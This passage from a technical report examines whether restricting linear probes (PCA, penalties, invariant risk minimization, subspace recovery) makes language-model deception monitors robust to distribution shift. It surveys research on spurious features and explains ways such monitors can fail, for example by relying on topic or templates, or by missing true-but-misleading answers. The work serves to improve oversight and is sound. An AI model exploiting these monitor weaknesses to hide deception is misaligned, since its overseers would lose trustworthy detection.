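In practice, developers do not know which features are stable. They could instead keep only the top principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* that this can help when the inputs shift.

They compare two ways of predicting a number y from a vector x. Ridge regression minimizes squared error plus an L2 penalty on the weights, with strength λ, and can use every direction. Principal component regression fits ordinary least squares using only the top k principal components of x.

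The true relation is y = x · β + noise, with the same weights β in the source and the target. Only the distribution of x changes (covariate shift). In the source, x varies a lot along a few "major" directions and a little along many "minor" ones. Tang and colleagues measure excess risk, which is how much the fitted model's squared error on the target exceeds that of the true weights.

Ridge regression sometimes needs no restriction. It fits some of the training noise using the minor directions, but when these greatly outnumber the examples, the noise is spread so thinly that it hardly affects a new prediction. Tang and colleagues show that this protection survives a shift if three conditions hold:

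- The signal lies mainly in the major directions.
- The shift within the major directions is bounded.
- The target's overall variance along the minor directions is similar to the source's or smaller.

Ridge regression then has the same rate of error as without a shift. The target's variance along the minor directions can have any pattern, as long as its overall size is small.

Problems arise when the target varies strongly along the minor directions. In one of the paper's examples, the source has k directions with variance 1 and roughly √n directions with variance of order 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The target has variance 1 in every direction. Errors along the minor directions were harmless on the source because the variance there was small, but they have their full effect on the target.

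A larger penalty cannot fix this, as a rough calculation ignoring constants shows. When λ is well above √n, noise in the minor directions adds about n/λ² to the excess risk, and shrinking the useful weights adds about λ²/n². Raising λ reduces the first term and increases the second. They are equal at λ = n^(3/4), where each is 1/√n. Tang and colleagues prove that no choice of λ gets ridge regression's excess risk below this order.

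Principal component regression keeps excess risk at order 1/n in the same example, because it gives the minor directions almost no weight. It must estimate the major directions from data, but the resulting error also shrinks like 1/n. With 100 times as much data, its excess risk falls by a factor of about 100, compared with at most 10 for ridge regression.

This is an advantage for restriction and requires no labelled target data, but the directions it removes contain only noise. An incidental feature is a different problem because it does predict the label in training.

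In the two-feature example, principal components do not help. The training data have variance 4.25 along the direction (1, 1.5) and variance 1 at right angles to it. The top component is therefore the direction the full classifier already uses, and keeping it alone gives the same 96%, 71% and 24%. A classifier needs the discarded component, 1.5 × stable − incidental, to separate the stable feature from the incidental one, even though it looks useless in training because its mean is zero for both classes.

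The example violates Tang and colleagues' assumption that the relation between x and y stays fixed. This assumption may also fail for real probes. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Linear probes still did well when trained and tested on each dataset separately, so the activations still contained the information, but their relation to correctness appeared to change between datasets. However, Ying and colleagues' joint probe suggests that a fixed relation may exist even where a probe trained on one domain misses it.

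### A rare signal may not be a major direction

Tang and colleagues' main result for principal component regression also assumes that the true weights are zero outside the major directions. *Calibrated Principal Component Regression* (2025) similarly finds that the method's risk depends on how well the true weights align with the retained directions. For a monitor of rare behaviour, the true weights could easily be nonzero outside the major directions.

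Suppose deception shifts activations by 5 units along some direction. If a share p of conversations is deceptive, the shift adds p(1 − p) × 5² to the variance along that direction. This is 6.25 in a balanced training set, but only about 0.025 in traffic where one conversation in a thousand is deceptive. Ordinary differences in topic or length could easily produce more variance along hundreds of other directions. A developer who keeps only the top principal components of ordinary traffic might therefore discard the deception direction, even though the two classes lie far apart along it.

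Computing the components on balanced data makes the signal more prominent, but it also does this for any incidental features that separate the two classes. *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (2026) points out that PCA's objective does not account for labels, rare events or how serious different errors are. In the worst case, all the information needed for a decision lies in directions with negligible variance.

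Language models use low-variance directions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, 2 of 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance in activations after the third block of layers. Projecting activations onto the top 8 dimensions, which held about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 dimensions, with 99.9% of the variance, still raised it to 145. The test covered next-word prediction, not deception, but it shows that the share of variance retained cannot be treated as the share of useful information retained.

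Biologists have a similar problem with rare cells, which add little to the total variance in gene activity. *A New Framework for Explainable Rare Cell Identification in Single-Cell Transcriptomics Data* (2026) compared searches for unusual cells that used principal components with searches that used the genes directly. In three datasets, the principal-component search had to go through 77–94% of the cells to find all the unusual cells identified from the genes. The gene search had to go through about 33–67% to find all those identified from the principal components. The two methods therefore disagree a lot about which cells are unusual, but the principal-component search was worse at finding the cells the other method identified.

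For deception probes there is direct evidence against choosing directions by variance, since the top-variance components in Yoo and Skapars' test failed to help.

### The easiest feature can be the incidental one

Research on simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favour simple patterns, gives reasons to think that restricting a classifier will push it away from the essential feature, although people often expect the opposite.

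Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features predict the label but differ in complexity. A single cut-off separates the classes on the simple feature, while the complex features need several because the classes alternate in bands. In one dataset, each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half alone was enough to predict the label.

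The researchers shuffled one feature at a time across test examples to find out which feature a network used. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50%, while shuffling the complex features barely changed it. The networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less predictive than the others.

This result does not transfer directly to linear probes, which can't use a feature that needs several cut-offs anyway. For a linear probe, an easy feature is one with a large scale. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for this in a simple linear model. If the incidental feature agrees with the label in a share α of training examples, the model favours it when

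incidental strength × (2α − 1) > stable strength

With 90% agreement, the incidental feature needs to be only 1.25 times as strong as the stable one, but with 75% agreement it needs to be twice as strong.

A preference for strong features also helps when the stable feature is the stronger one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a misleading pixel to images of digits and varied its brightness. Ordinary gradient descent, which has more simplicity bias than the Muon training method, did better when the pixel was faint. Muon learns features more evenly and did better when the pixel was bright.

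Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show how the usual L2 penalty creates this preference. Rescale the principal components so that each has variance 1, and let v_k be the probe's weight on the k-th rescaled component. If the original variance of that component was σ_k², the penalty becomes

λ Σ v_k² / σ_k²

The penalty for relying on a component with variance 1 is therefore 100 times the penalty for relying equally on one with variance 100. Keeping only the top components goes further and prevents the classifier from using the others at all.

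Holstege and colleagues propose the opposite, whitening the data by training the probe on the rescaled components. They tested this on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. Whitening added 13.5 percentage points to worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handles worst. On MultiNLI, a language task in which negation words are the incidental feature, whitening made no significant difference. They suggest that negation may not be a simple feature there and may sometimes be needed to get the answer right.

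Whitening corrects for scale but not for how informative a feature is. In the two-feature example, the incidental feature has a higher weight because it separates the training classes better. With plenty of data, whitening would leave the two weights in the same ratio of 1 to 1.5.

Tang and colleagues advise keeping only high-variance directions because they assume that the low-variance ones contain noise, while Holstege and colleagues advise whitening because they assume that the high-variance ones contain the incidental features. Both assumptions can be true of the same activations. Whitening can also inflate uninformative directions when data are scarce, so Holstege and colleagues use a more conservative estimate of the variances. Neither argument gives a developer a way to tell from variance alone whether a direction is stable.

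### Penalties tuned on familiar data

Developers usually choose regularization strength by testing on held-out familiar data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) shows that this procedure can favour incidental features.

In their setup, the label depends only on a core feature, such as the object in a photograph. The background correlates with the object but is otherwise unrelated to the label. To measure reliance on the background, they pair it with an unrelated object and calculate whether the model's output still varies with the original label.

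With more examples than dimensions and no penalty, linear regression does not rely on the background on average. Adding a ridge penalty creates some reliance, because the model can use the background to predict part of the label while adding little to the penalty. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions including plentiful data, the penalty with the lowest error on familiar data lies in a range where reliance on the background still increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty for familiar data will therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the background.

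A very large penalty brings their measure back to zero, but only because it shrinks all the model's outputs. That would not help a monitor, because shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change how it ranks conversations.

Leaving out the penalty does not always avoid the problem either. Bombari and Mondelli also studied a model with far more random features than training examples, and it behaved like ridge regression with a positive penalty even when no explicit penalty was applied. Many activation probes have more dimensions than examples, so they may have a similar built-in bias.

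### How complex is the incidental feature?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict whether limiting a learner will help. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length for N examples is

bits to describe the rule + N × bits per example to correct its predictions

Suppose a rule based on topic takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.5 bits per example to correct its errors, while a rule based on deception takes 400 bits plus 0.2 per example. The topic rule gives the shorter total description up to 1,000 examples, and the deception rule does beyond that. So when an incidental feature such as topic is simple, more data and more capacity help the learner move to a stable feature such as deception.

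The prediction reverses if the incidental feature is complex but very predictive. Marty and colleagues tested both cases on images of handwritten digits, with networks that had to tell whether the digit was small or large. When the incidental feature was the digit's colour, which is simple, networks moved from colour to digit shape as the amount of data grew. When it was a watermark, which is complex because the networks had to memorize many patterns to use it, they moved from digit shape to the watermark. Across settings, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976.

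Limiting a learner's capacity can therefore keep it from using a complicated shortcut, but can also leave it relying on a simple one. Most of the incidental features that diagnostic tests have found in activation monitors, such as wording and a prompt's domain, are simple, so reducing a probe's capacity is unlikely to remove them unless the developer also controls which directions remain.

### Extra capacity and memorized exceptions

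Some experimental evidence also favours smaller models. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers of different sizes on data where most examples followed an incidental pattern and a minority broke it. Larger models did better on average but worse on the minority.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the models had to identify blond hair, which was much more common among the women. The smallest model had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while models large enough to fit all the training data exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model, which had 90 random features, had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fit all the training data.

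This happens because a large model can use the incidental feature for most examples and memorize the exceptions. Suppose 90% of 3,000 training examples follow the incidental pattern. A model using that pattern has to memorize the other 300. If the stable feature is noisy and misclassifies 16% of examples, a model using it has to memorize 480. Training tends to produce small weights, and each memorized example makes the weights larger, so the large model learns to rely on the incidental feature. A small model cannot memorize the exceptions, so it has to learn a rule that works for them too.

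This argument supports restricting a probe, but the small models did better only when training gave the minority groups extra weight, which requires knowing which examples belong to them. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size.

For lower capacity to help, the training data must also contain exceptions to the spurious cue. In Nyoma's data, the role-play template marked every lie, so a probe could rely on the template without memorizing any exceptions, and lowering its capacity would not reduce that reliance.

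Balancing the groups reduced worst-group error more than shrinking the model did. Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the CelebA data. A large model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on the full dataset, and its average error was about the same. Once the groups were balanced, increasing model size reduced both worst-group and average error.

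### Removing an incidental feature can have side effects

Even when a developer knows which feature is incidental, removing it can increase error. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that this can happen even if the remaining features fully determine the label.

Their smallest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and an incidental feature, s = z₁ + αz₂. The true answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Among the rules that fit it, training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

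Without s, the rule is 2z₁, which ignores z₂ because the training data contain no information about it. With s, the rule is z₁ + s, since two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 2. Substituting for s gives 2z₁ + αz₂. If α = 2, this rule is exactly right, and removing s makes the model worse. If α = −1, the rule gives z₂ a weight with the wrong sign, and removing s helps. The training example is identical in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from it which one applies.

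In experiments, removing an incidental feature lowered average accuracy only slightly. Khani and Liang trained networks to recognize lipstick in CelebA photographs, with earrings as the incidental feature. Removing the earrings feature lowered average accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick rose from 33.3% to 59.1%, while accuracy on people with both fell from 95.0% to 84.1%. That could be a good trade for a monitor that will be used on many cases like the first group. In a related experiment with pairs of digits, the gap between the models with and without the incidental feature shrank as the training set grew.

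Removing one incidental feature can also increase reliance on another. Suppose three features have the same value in the training data and their weights must add up to 2. Training gives each a weight of 2/3, but if the developer removes one, the other two get a weight of 1 each. Khani and Liang found the same effect in CelebA, where a network without access to hair colour was more sensitive to changes in the earrings feature. A developer who erases topic from a monitor's activations should therefore check whether the monitor now depends more on template or wording.

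## Domain generalization research and its negative results

Erasing one incidental feature can make a probe rely on another, and developers rarely have a complete list of such features. Domain generalization methods are meant to work without such a list. They train on several datasets collected under different conditions, called environments, and favour features that predict the label in the same way in all of them.

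*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a classifier can do well by using the background. Suppose 80% of the cows from one country stand on grass and 90% of those from another. The background's link to the label then varies between countries, while the link between the animal's shape and the label stays the same. Ordinary training (ERM) pools and shuffles the photographs, which discards the information about which links vary.

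The aim is to find a predictor f that does well in the worst environment:

minimize over f: max over e of Rᵉ(f)

Here Rᵉ(f) is the average error in environment e, and the maximum is over all environments that might occur, including ones the developer has never seen. Because there is no data from the unseen environments, every method has to assume something about how they resemble the training environments.

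### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w on top of it. The training problem has two levels:

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)
subject to: w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every training environment e

If Φ includes the background, the best weight on it differs between the two countries, so no single w satisfies the constraint. Leaving out the background removes this conflict.

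This problem is hard to solve directly, because checking the constraint means training a classifier for every environment each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

In this version, Φ produces the final score and w is a single number that multiplies it. The gradient is zero if scaling all scores slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. For a logistic probe with score s, probability p and label y, the gradient is the average of (p − y)s. The penalty is therefore positive for a probe that is overconfident in one dataset and underconfident in another.

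A small regression example from the same paper shows that an invariant predictor can be less accurate on familiar data. The outcome Y equals a cause X₁ plus noise with variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1. σ² is 10 in the first training environment and 20 in the second. The best prediction from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A prediction from X₁ alone is invariant because its weight is 1 in both environments.

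When σ² is 10, the invariant rule has a mean squared error of 10, compared with 0.9 for the rule that uses both variables. If the variance of the noise in X₂ grows from 1 to 100 in a new environment, the invariant rule's error is still 10, while the other rule's rises to about 83.

Two simpler methods don't work in this example. Minimizing the error in the worst *training* environment amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments, so the predictor still relies on X₂. Forcing the features to have the same distribution in every environment would remove X₁, because its spread differs between environments.

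Monitors have a similar problem when deception is more common in one dataset than in another. Suppose 50% of the examples are deceptive in one dataset and 10% in the other. If a representation has the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses it flags the same share of examples in each, so its error rates on the two datasets must add up to at least 40 percentage points. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) uses a general form of this bound to argue that matching representations across environments can increase error.

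### Stable features need not be causes

IRM is based on the hope that a feature with the same relation to the label in every environment is a cause of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under their definition of the possible environments, a predictor is invariant across all of them exactly when it uses only the label's direct causes.

With a narrower set of environments, features other than the causes can also be stable. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) construct a case where the causes are not the best features to use. Ten binary causes determine the label, except that random noise flips it 20% of the time. Another variable, W, predicts the noise almost perfectly in the training environments but not in the target. A third kind of variable, Z, is an effect of the label and in every environment usually has the same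 value as the label.

| Predictor uses | Error, source 1 | Error, source 2 | Error, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The predictor that uses Z is nearly as accurate as the best one on familiar data and far more accurate than the causal one on the target. A deception monitor could therefore find a reliable by-product of lying as useful as whatever makes the model lie. A large loss of accuracy on familiar data is also not always necessary. A developer who accepts 20% error here has picked a stable predictor, though a better one is available.

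### How many environments are enough?

IRM needs enough variety in the training environments to expose every incidental feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) calculate how much variety is needed in a simple model where all features are normally distributed given the label. The invariant features have the same mean and variance in every environment. The incidental features have dₑ dimensions, and their means and variances change between environments. The learner sees a mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from each of E environments.

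If the mixing is linear and E is greater than dₑ, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only invariant features, except in degenerate cases. If E is dₑ or less, some predictor that uses incidental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error than the invariant predictor, so solving the training problem perfectly does not produce the invariant one.

Several unstable features can add up to one that looks stable. For example, a monitor might use one stable feature, with mean +1 for deceptive conversations and −1 for honest ones, and two incidental features, a role-play template and alarming vocabulary. All three have variance 1 and are independent given the label. In training dataset A, the template has mean ±2 and the vocabulary has mean ±1. In dataset B, the two means are swapped.

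Each incidental feature needs a different weight in the two datasets, so IRM would exclude either one alone. But their sum has mean ±3 and variance 2 in both datasets, so its best weight is the same in both. A classifier is right 84% of the time using only the stable feature, 98% using only the sum, and 99% using both. IRM therefore selects the classifier that uses both the stable feature and the sum. If the incidental features reverse in deployment, to means of ∓2 and ∓1, that classifier's accuracy drops to about 7%.

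A third dataset can reveal the problem. If the template has mean ±2 in that dataset and the vocabulary has mean ∓1, their sum has mean ±1 and needs a smaller weight than before. No other combination of the two cues has the same best weight in all three datasets, which leaves only the stable feature. Three environments satisfy the theorem's requirement for two incidental dimensions.

With nonlinear predictors, adding environments helps less. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs near the training environments and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 100 incidental dimensions, it can match the ideal predictor on all but about 4 in a million training examples, so the penalty is tiny. In a distant enough environment, it predicts the same as ERM on nearly every input, and if the incidental correlations reverse there, it can be wrong more than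 97% of the time.

This proof shows that the IRM penalty cannot rule out such a predictor, but it does not show that training will find it. It also does not apply to a linear probe, which uses the same weights for every input. The linear result is the relevant one for most activation monitors.

### Counting environments for an activation probe

Arjovsky and colleagues give a sufficient condition that is met by roughly d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of dimensions in the input and r the number in the representation. For Llama 3.2-3B's activations, which have 3,072 dimensions, and a three-dimensional representation, that is roughly 4,093 environments, whereas Mahadik and Skapars had ten datasets.

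They call this condition pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues' requirement is also less demanding, because it depends on the number of incidental dimensions and not on the total number of dimensions in the activation. If topic, template, authorship and length took up one direction each, five suitably varied datasets would be enough. If incidental features took up 50 directions, the developer would need 51. With only ten, the guarantee would fail, and a predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint could still use 41 dimensions of incidental features.

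Ying and colleagues estimate that activations have an effective dimension below 100, which lowers the worst-case number of datasets from thousands to about a hundred, still well above ten.

The penalty version of IRM constrains a linear probe even less. It imposes one equation per environment on the whole weight vector, so ten datasets give ten equations for 3,072 weights. A probe that separates its training data perfectly may not be constrained at all. As its scores s grow, the predicted probability p approaches the label y on every training example, and the average of (p − y)s goes to zero in every dataset. This happens whether the probe uses deception or topic, so the penalty does not favour either.

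This is a reason to combine invariance with restriction. A probe limited to a few directions usually cannot fit every training example, so its errors can differ between datasets, which gives the penalty something to measure. Image classifiers provide some related evidence. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023), Zhang, Sharma and colleagues widened a small network beyond its usual 390 units per layer, and nearly all the IRM variants they tested became less accurate in new environments.

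Reducing the dimension first also lowers the number of environments needed. Three directions can contain at most three incidental dimensions, so four suitably varied datasets meet that requirement. But the projection must leave the stable feature separable from the incidental ones. Suppose it reduces the monitor's three features to two numbers, stable + template and stable + vocabulary. Any weighted sum of these that cancels both incidental features also cancels the stable one, so even with enough datasets, no predictor of this form can use the stable feature alone.

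A random projection will usually cause this problem if there are more incidental dimensions than retained directions. A developer who instead searches through thousands of directions for three that behave alike in all ten datasets faces the same counting problem in the search. Reducing the dimensions can help only if the directions come from another source, such as contrasting prompts or prior knowledge about the model.

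More datasets do not help if they all share the same incidental feature. For example, treating the three subjects in Nyoma's experiment as environments would make their shared role-play template look invariant.

### Finding the subspace that does not move

Invariant-feature subspace recovery makes the choice of directions explicit. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, propose two versions. The simpler one, ISR-Mean, has four steps:

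1. Average the positive examples in each environment.
2. Run principal component analysis on these averages.
3. Keep the directions along which the averages vary least.
4. Train an ordinary linear classifier on those directions.

Unlike ordinary principal component methods, ISR-Mean discards directions because the class average moves along them from one environment to another.

In the monitor example, the average values of the stable feature, template and vocabulary for deceptive conversations are (1, 2, 1) in dataset A and (1, 1, 2) in dataset B. These averages differ only along template minus vocabulary, so both the stable feature and the sum of the two cues look invariant. The sum is 3 in both datasets but 1 in the third, whose average is (1, 2, −1). ISR-Mean thus needs one more environment than there are incidental dimensions, the same number as IRM, but it avoids IRM's difficult optimization.

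With real activations, the shortage of datasets is severe. The averages of ten datasets can differ along at most nine directions, so a 3,072-dimensional activation has at least 3,063 directions along which they don't differ. Most of these probably have nothing to do with deception, and some may contain incidental features that happen not to differ between the ten datasets. If the developer kept them all, the method would remove nine nuisance directions and the probe could still use almost all the others.

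The other version, ISR-Cov, needs only two environments, provided the variance of the incidental features differs between them. In this model, the covariance matrix within a class is the sum of an invariant part and an incidental part. Subtracting one environment's matrix from the other's cancels the invariant part, so the invariant directions are those along which the difference is zero.

That requires far fewer environments, but it also requires good estimates of the covariance matrices. Even the largest of Mahadik and Skapars' datasets would give a matrix with nonzero variance in at most 598 of 3,072 directions, so a developer would again need to reduce the dimension first. The theorem also assumes that all incidental features within an environment have the same variance, which is unlikely for activations.

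Wang, Si and colleagues also applied their methods to the hidden features of trained neural networks, which is close to training a probe on frozen activations. On two image datasets and one text dataset, ISR-Mean consistently raised accuracy on the worst-performing group, both for networks trained with ERM and for networks trained with extra weight on difficult groups. This is encouraging for restricting monitors to fewer directions, though the gain came from choosing directions by their stability between environments rather than from using fewer of them.

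### When the bottleneck is too tight

Another way to limit capacity is to penalize the information a representation keeps about the input. Ahuja and colleagues combined this penalty, known as an information bottleneck, with IRM in their 2021 method, IB-IRM. They reasoned that among representations that satisfy the invariance constraint, the one that keeps the least information is less likely to include incidental features.

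Vuong and colleagues argue that this can backfire when there are few training environments. A representation can support a predictor that works everywhere only if it keeps *all* the invariant information in the input, and the smallest representation that works in training may not keep all of it. Suppose a model's lies in training involve both a false statement and an intention to mislead, each with its own direction in the activations. Either direction is enough to label the training data, so a tight bottleneck keeps only one. If it keeps the direction for falsity, the monitor will miss a misleading answer that contains only true statements.

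They varied the strength of the bottleneck on PACS, a dataset of objects shown as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained the classifier on three styles and tested it on the fourth. Accuracy averaged over the four styles was 88.1% at a bottleneck strength of 1, 86.5% at 10 and 75.8% at 100, the default in IB-IRM.

Most of the loss came from sketches, where accuracy fell from 82.6% to 44.1%. Accuracy on photographs barely changed, from 97.7% to 97.5%. Sketches lack the colour and texture that a classifier can use in other styles, so a classifier that has discarded shape information has little to use. A developer who tested the tightest bottleneck only on photographs would have concluded that it barely reduced accuracy.

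### What the benchmarks found

The most influential negative result comes from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed, with seven image datasets and nine training methods, including ERM and IRM. They held out one environment at a time and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

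When they chose settings using held-back training data, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy in the hidden environments, and the eight specialized methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. ERM also beat the best published results on the four standard datasets where they made that comparison. They attribute this to larger networks, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

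Most of the datasets don't test whether invariance helps against incidental features, so these results don't show that it is useless for that. In six of the seven, the environments change how images look but probably not how their content relates to the label. The exception is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed for IRM. The task is to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, with 25% of the labels flipped at random. Each digit is red or green. In the original version, the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

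A classifier that uses only the digit is right 75% of the time in every environment. One that uses only the colour is right 85% of the time on average in training, but only 10% of the time in the test environment, where the relationship between colour and label is reversed. Ignoring colour therefore lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on familiar data and raises it by 65 on the new data, so it improves overall accuracy once more than about 13% of inputs come from the test environment.

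Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can trade accuracy on familiar data for robustness. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues tested seven IRM variants on Colored MNIST in 19 environments, where the link between colour and label ranged from strong to strongly reversed. Standard empirical risk minimization (ERM) averaged 49% accuracy, with a gap of 91 points between its best and worst environments. The IRM variants averaged 65–69%, and when they were trained with small batches, their gap was at most about 2 points. A classifier trained on uncoloured digits averaged 73%.

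The advantage disappeared on more realistic images. ERM scored 70.0% on PACS, and the variants scored between 68.1% and 70.2%. On VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, ERM scored 63.2% and the variants between 62.3% and 63.4%. The researchers also built a task from the CelebA photographs in which hair colour was a misleading cue for smiling, and ERM again did about as well as the variants. Invariance seems to help most when the relationship between one strong cue and the label changes sharply between environments.

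### Hospitals as environments

Medical data offer a more realistic test, since developers often train a model on data from some hospitals and use it at others. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared ERM with seven specialized methods on intensive-care records and chest X-rays.

For the X-rays, they trained models on two American datasets to predict eight diagnoses and tested them on a Spanish dataset. ERM had an AUROC of 0.862, and the other methods ranged from 0.794 to 0.857. A model trained on the Spanish data scored 0.894, so there was room to improve on ERM, but none of the other methods did. When the task was only to detect pneumonia, one of these methods, CORAL, scored 0.756 to ERM's 0.718, though ERM's score varied considerably between runs.

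The intensive-care task was to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. A model trained with ERM on data from other regions scored 0.879 on hospitals in the American South, doing at least as well as models trained with data from the South. The South was therefore not really a new environment for this task, and strengthening the invariance penalty significantly worsened performance there. A monitor could lose accuracy in the same way if its developer restricts it to prepare for a shift that does not occur.

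The researchers then added an artificial cue to the patient records, a copy of the label with some of its values flipped. In the most extreme case, the cue was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the test region. ERM's AUROC fell from 0.879 without the cue to 0.305 with it. The specialized methods scored higher, between 0.317 and 0.400, but all the methods still ranked patients worse than chance.

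Removing the cue by hand worked far better here than any method that had to identify it from three environments. When the cue was weaker, and wrong for 20–40% of training patients, the best specialized method scored 0.726 and ERM scored 0.694. When the cue carried almost no information in training, ERM scored 0.865 and the best alternative scored 0.872.

In a related test with a noisy cue, the researchers made the training regions differ more from one another, and ERM's AUROC rose from 0.388 to 0.556 with no change to its objective. Diverse environments can help ordinary training too, so a fair comparison requires training ERM on the same diverse data.

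### Newer results and larger models

The comparison with ERM has not changed much since. On five DomainBed datasets, Vuong and colleagues report average accuracies of 63.3% for ERM, 61.6% for IRM, 61.9% for V-REx and 62.6% for IB-IRM. SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training, raised ERM to 66.9%. Adding any of the three invariance methods to SWAD lowered the average accuracy to between 64.9% and 65.4%.

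Some restrictions do help. Vuong and colleagues' method aligns representations between environments only among examples that receive the same prediction from the classifier. This avoids forcing deceptive and honest examples together when their proportions differ between environments. The method averaged 64.6% alone and 67.9% with SWAD, about one point above the strongest unrestricted baseline.

The models in these studies are image classifiers, whereas a monitor reads a much larger pretrained model. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *diversity shift*, where the style of the data changes, from *correlation shift*, where incidental features change their relation to the label. It reports that large pretrained models reduce the problem of diversity shift but do not solve correlation shift. This fits the failure of lie probes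 on Llama-3.3-70B when obedience and honesty no longer coincided.

### Choosing a restriction without target data

Every restriction has settings, such as how many directions to keep, which ones to keep, and how large a penalty to apply. A developer has to choose them without labelled data from deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing settings and found that which way they used mattered more than the training method.

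| Data used to choose settings | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back training data | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test environment itself | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The Colored MNIST figures are averages across its three environments, each held out in turn for testing. When the researchers tuned IRM on the test environment, it reached 70.2%, well above ERM's 58.5%. When they tuned it on held-out training data, it did no better than ERM. The settings that make IRM work lower accuracy on data where colour is still a good cue, so ordinary validation does not select them.

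Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call selection on the test environment an oracle method and do not accept it as a valid benchmark. Yoo and Skapars used labelled target data to choose components, which is oracle selection in this sense.

Holding out whole environments did worse here than holding out random examples, although it seems closer to the real problem. This is probably because Colored MNIST has only two training environments, so holding one out leaves only one to train on. On the other six datasets, ERM lost less than one point on average. Holding out one dataset at a time is more reasonable with ten deception datasets, though it still assumes that deployment data will differ from the ten about as much as they differ from each other.

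A better option is a validation set in which the incidental feature no longer predicts the label. When Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues chose settings this way in the clinical study, using an environment where the artificial cue was wrong half the time, ERM's AUROC in the reversed test region rose by 0.373, from 0.305 to 0.678. The best specialized method, IRM, reached 0.733, so changing the objective as well added only 0.055.

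Li and colleagues try to construct such a set from the training data. They train a network to predict which environment an example came from, given its label. To do this, the network has to represent whatever varies between environments, such as colour. They then pair each example with one that has a similar representation but the opposite label, so a red low digit might be matched with a red high digit. In the resulting set, colour no longer predicts the label.

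Plain ERM, trained and validated on these pairs, averaged 71.2% on Colored MNIST, close to the 75% ceiling, and scored 69.7% in the reversed environment. Neither training nor validation used the test environment. For a monitor, the equivalent would be to match deceptive and honest conversations that share a template or topic. This works only if the training data contain such matches and the incidental feature varies enough between datasets for the network to detect it.

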